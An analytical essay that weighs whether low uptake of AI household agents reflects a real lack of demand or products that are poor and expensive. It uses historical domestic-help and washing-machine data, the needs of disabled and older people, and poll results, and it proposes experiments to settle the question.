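Many people pay others to do their household tasks when they can afford it, which suggests that they don't dislike delegation itself. Scott and Pavlisa report that in Britain in 1963, 19.2% of the lowest-spending quarter of households and 32.5% of the highest-spending quarter paid for domestic help or child-minding within a two-week period. By 1968 the shares had fallen to 5.4% and 14.5%. Full employment was making paid help more expensive, and machines were replacing some of it.

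The average American spends about two hours a week on grocery shopping, paperwork and other household management. A human assistant who did all of it for $25 an hour would cost $50 a week, which is worthwhile only for people who value their time at more than $25 an hour. If software did the job equally well for $5 a week, it would be worthwhile for anyone who valued their time at more than $2.50 an hour. On this view, most households have never refused such help, because nobody has offered it to them at a worthwhile price.

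Nearly half of the millionaires in Whillans and colleagues' research paid for no household help. Some may have had a partner who did the work, and others may not have wanted a stranger in the house. But if so many people go without competent help they can afford, better and cheaper software probably won't persuade everyone to use it either.

A human assistant also offers knowledge of the household and accountability that an AI assistant doesn't. A housekeeper who has worked for the family for three years has seen the daughter's rash, can smell that the new detergent is scented, and notices the cabbage without being told. If she buys the wrong bottle, the family can ask her why, and she has a job and a reputation to lose. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the family's only recourse may be the shop's returns policy.

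These differences weaken the comparison, but they don't show that people don't want help. Software can already remember the rash. A company could provide some accountability by promising to refund any wrong purchase, though that wouldn't make the assistant care about the daughter. Noticing things around the house is the hardest part to match. If families hired housekeepers mainly for that, or for the physical work, the demand for housekeepers is weak evidence about the demand for an assistant that fills shopping baskets.

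### When a task is hard

Both essays are about "normal" or "regular" people, for whom most household tasks are dull at worst. For others the same tasks are difficult. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair needs two minutes to reach a light switch that his neighbour could reach in two seconds. If he does this ten times a day, he spends 2 hours and 20 minutes a week on it, worth $35 at $15 an hour. Automating the light would save him sixty times as much as the 58 cents a week it would save his neighbour. He may value it for other reasons too, such as not having to ask his wife to turn off the lamp.

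When shopping, someone who is blind may have to ask a shop worker or a relative to compare detergents. An assistant that reads out ingredients and prices lets them choose without asking anyone. They might want less help from the assistant than a sighted shopper would, because they need the information but can make the decision themselves.

Checking can also be harder. A blind shopper can't see that a bottle is the scented kind, and someone with failing memory may not remember what they asked for. Mistakes may take longer to fix, since a return that takes the mother 20 minutes could take a frail person a whole afternoon. These people would gain the most from a reliable assistant but can lose the most from an unreliable one, so low use among them would be a particularly poor guide to what they want.

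Large surveys seldom report disabled people's answers separately, so it isn't clear how many of them use AI agents for household tasks. The surveys do report answers by age, and older people are more likely than the young to refuse automatic buying. In 1953, British households whose head was between 35 and 44 were the most likely to own appliances, and ownership was substantially lower where the head was older. Scott and Pavlisa suggest that older people were more set in their routines, though many also had less money. But age groups are a crude measure, because they put a healthy retired person with time to walk round the shops in the same group as an 85-year-old who can't carry the bags.

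### Whether trying an assistant changes minds

Patel argues that people dislike AI because they have used it, so advertising will not change their minds. In the polls Patel cites, young people use AI the most and feel worst about it. Gallup found that 18% of Generation Z felt hopeful about AI, down from 27% a year earlier, and 31% felt angry about it, up from 22%.

But the polls asked about AI in general. Someone can be angry about lost jobs or fake images and still ask a chatbot how to cook a cabbage. Generation Z adults like AI least, but in the Ipsos poll they were far more willing than people in late middle age to let an agent buy things without approval. General opinion of AI is therefore a bad guide to demand for household help.

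Wheeler and colleagues' finding that people who had already used AI wanted more automation suggests the opposite, but it could arise even if using AI changed nobody's mind. Suppose 30 of 100 people want a lot of automation (3 on the researchers' scale) and 70 want only a little (1). If 24 of the first group and 14 of the second try an assistant, and nobody's preference changes, those who tried it will average 2.3 and the rest 1.2.

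The clearest record of people changing their minds after a trial comes from washing machines. Maytag, the leading American maker, told its salesmen to offer a free wash in the customer's home and to press the offer even on housewives who had no intention of buying. According to Scott, the company was said to expect six demonstrations to lead to three machines being left in homes for a while and one sale. Seeing the machine wash their own laundry apparently won over some people who hadn't planned to buy, though five in six still didn't. But salesmen also put heavy pressure on these households, and those that refused even a free wash aren't counted.

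Studies that follow the same people over time would be better evidence. But Blank and colleagues' browsing records and Li, Balloccu and colleagues' diet-chatbot trial did not measure which tasks people would hand over to an assistant, and Stripe's count of returning buyers leaves out people who gave up.

### Evidence that could settle it

In 2026, Instant Checkout failed and Muse grew quickly. Each side of the argument can cite one of these events as evidence and attribute the other to special circumstances. To tell whether people don't want automation or just lack a good product, researchers would have to change the product while keeping the people the same.

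One way to test this is to have people do the work of a better assistant than now exists. Researchers could recruit 900 households that had shown no particular interest in AI and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get a current assistant free for six months. The second would get the same app, but trained staff would correct every shopping basket and plan before it went out, and would contact the family only about awkward items. Participants would know that staff might see their orders. The third group would get no assistant, to show how habits changed without one.

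If the second group handed over no more tasks than the first, mistakes weren't holding people back, and the sceptics would have a strong case. If it handed over many more, the product was the problem. The researchers should compare the groups in the sixth month rather than the first, because curiosity wears off. They should also count each task separately, since a family might hand over buying detergent in the first week and never give up planning dinner. Charging some families $5 a month and others $20 would show whether those who kept using it valued it enough to pay.

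The trial could understate the second group's use, because some families might dislike having strangers look over their shopping more than they dislike mistakes. A cheaper but less exact test would avoid this problem. Companies regularly replace their assistants with better versions, and could release each one to a random half of their customers a month early, then publish how many tasks each half delegated.

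Both sides also need to say in advance what would prove them wrong. Otherwise, believers in latent demand can explain any failure by saying the product isn't quite good enough. Agents succeeded 57% of the time in Visa's autumn test, and those believers could name a success rate, such as 95%, at which they expect ordinary families to start letting agents make purchases. If agents reach that rate at a low price, with access to the main shops, and people still only ask them for advice two years later, the most natural explanation will be the one Patel and Lopatto gave.
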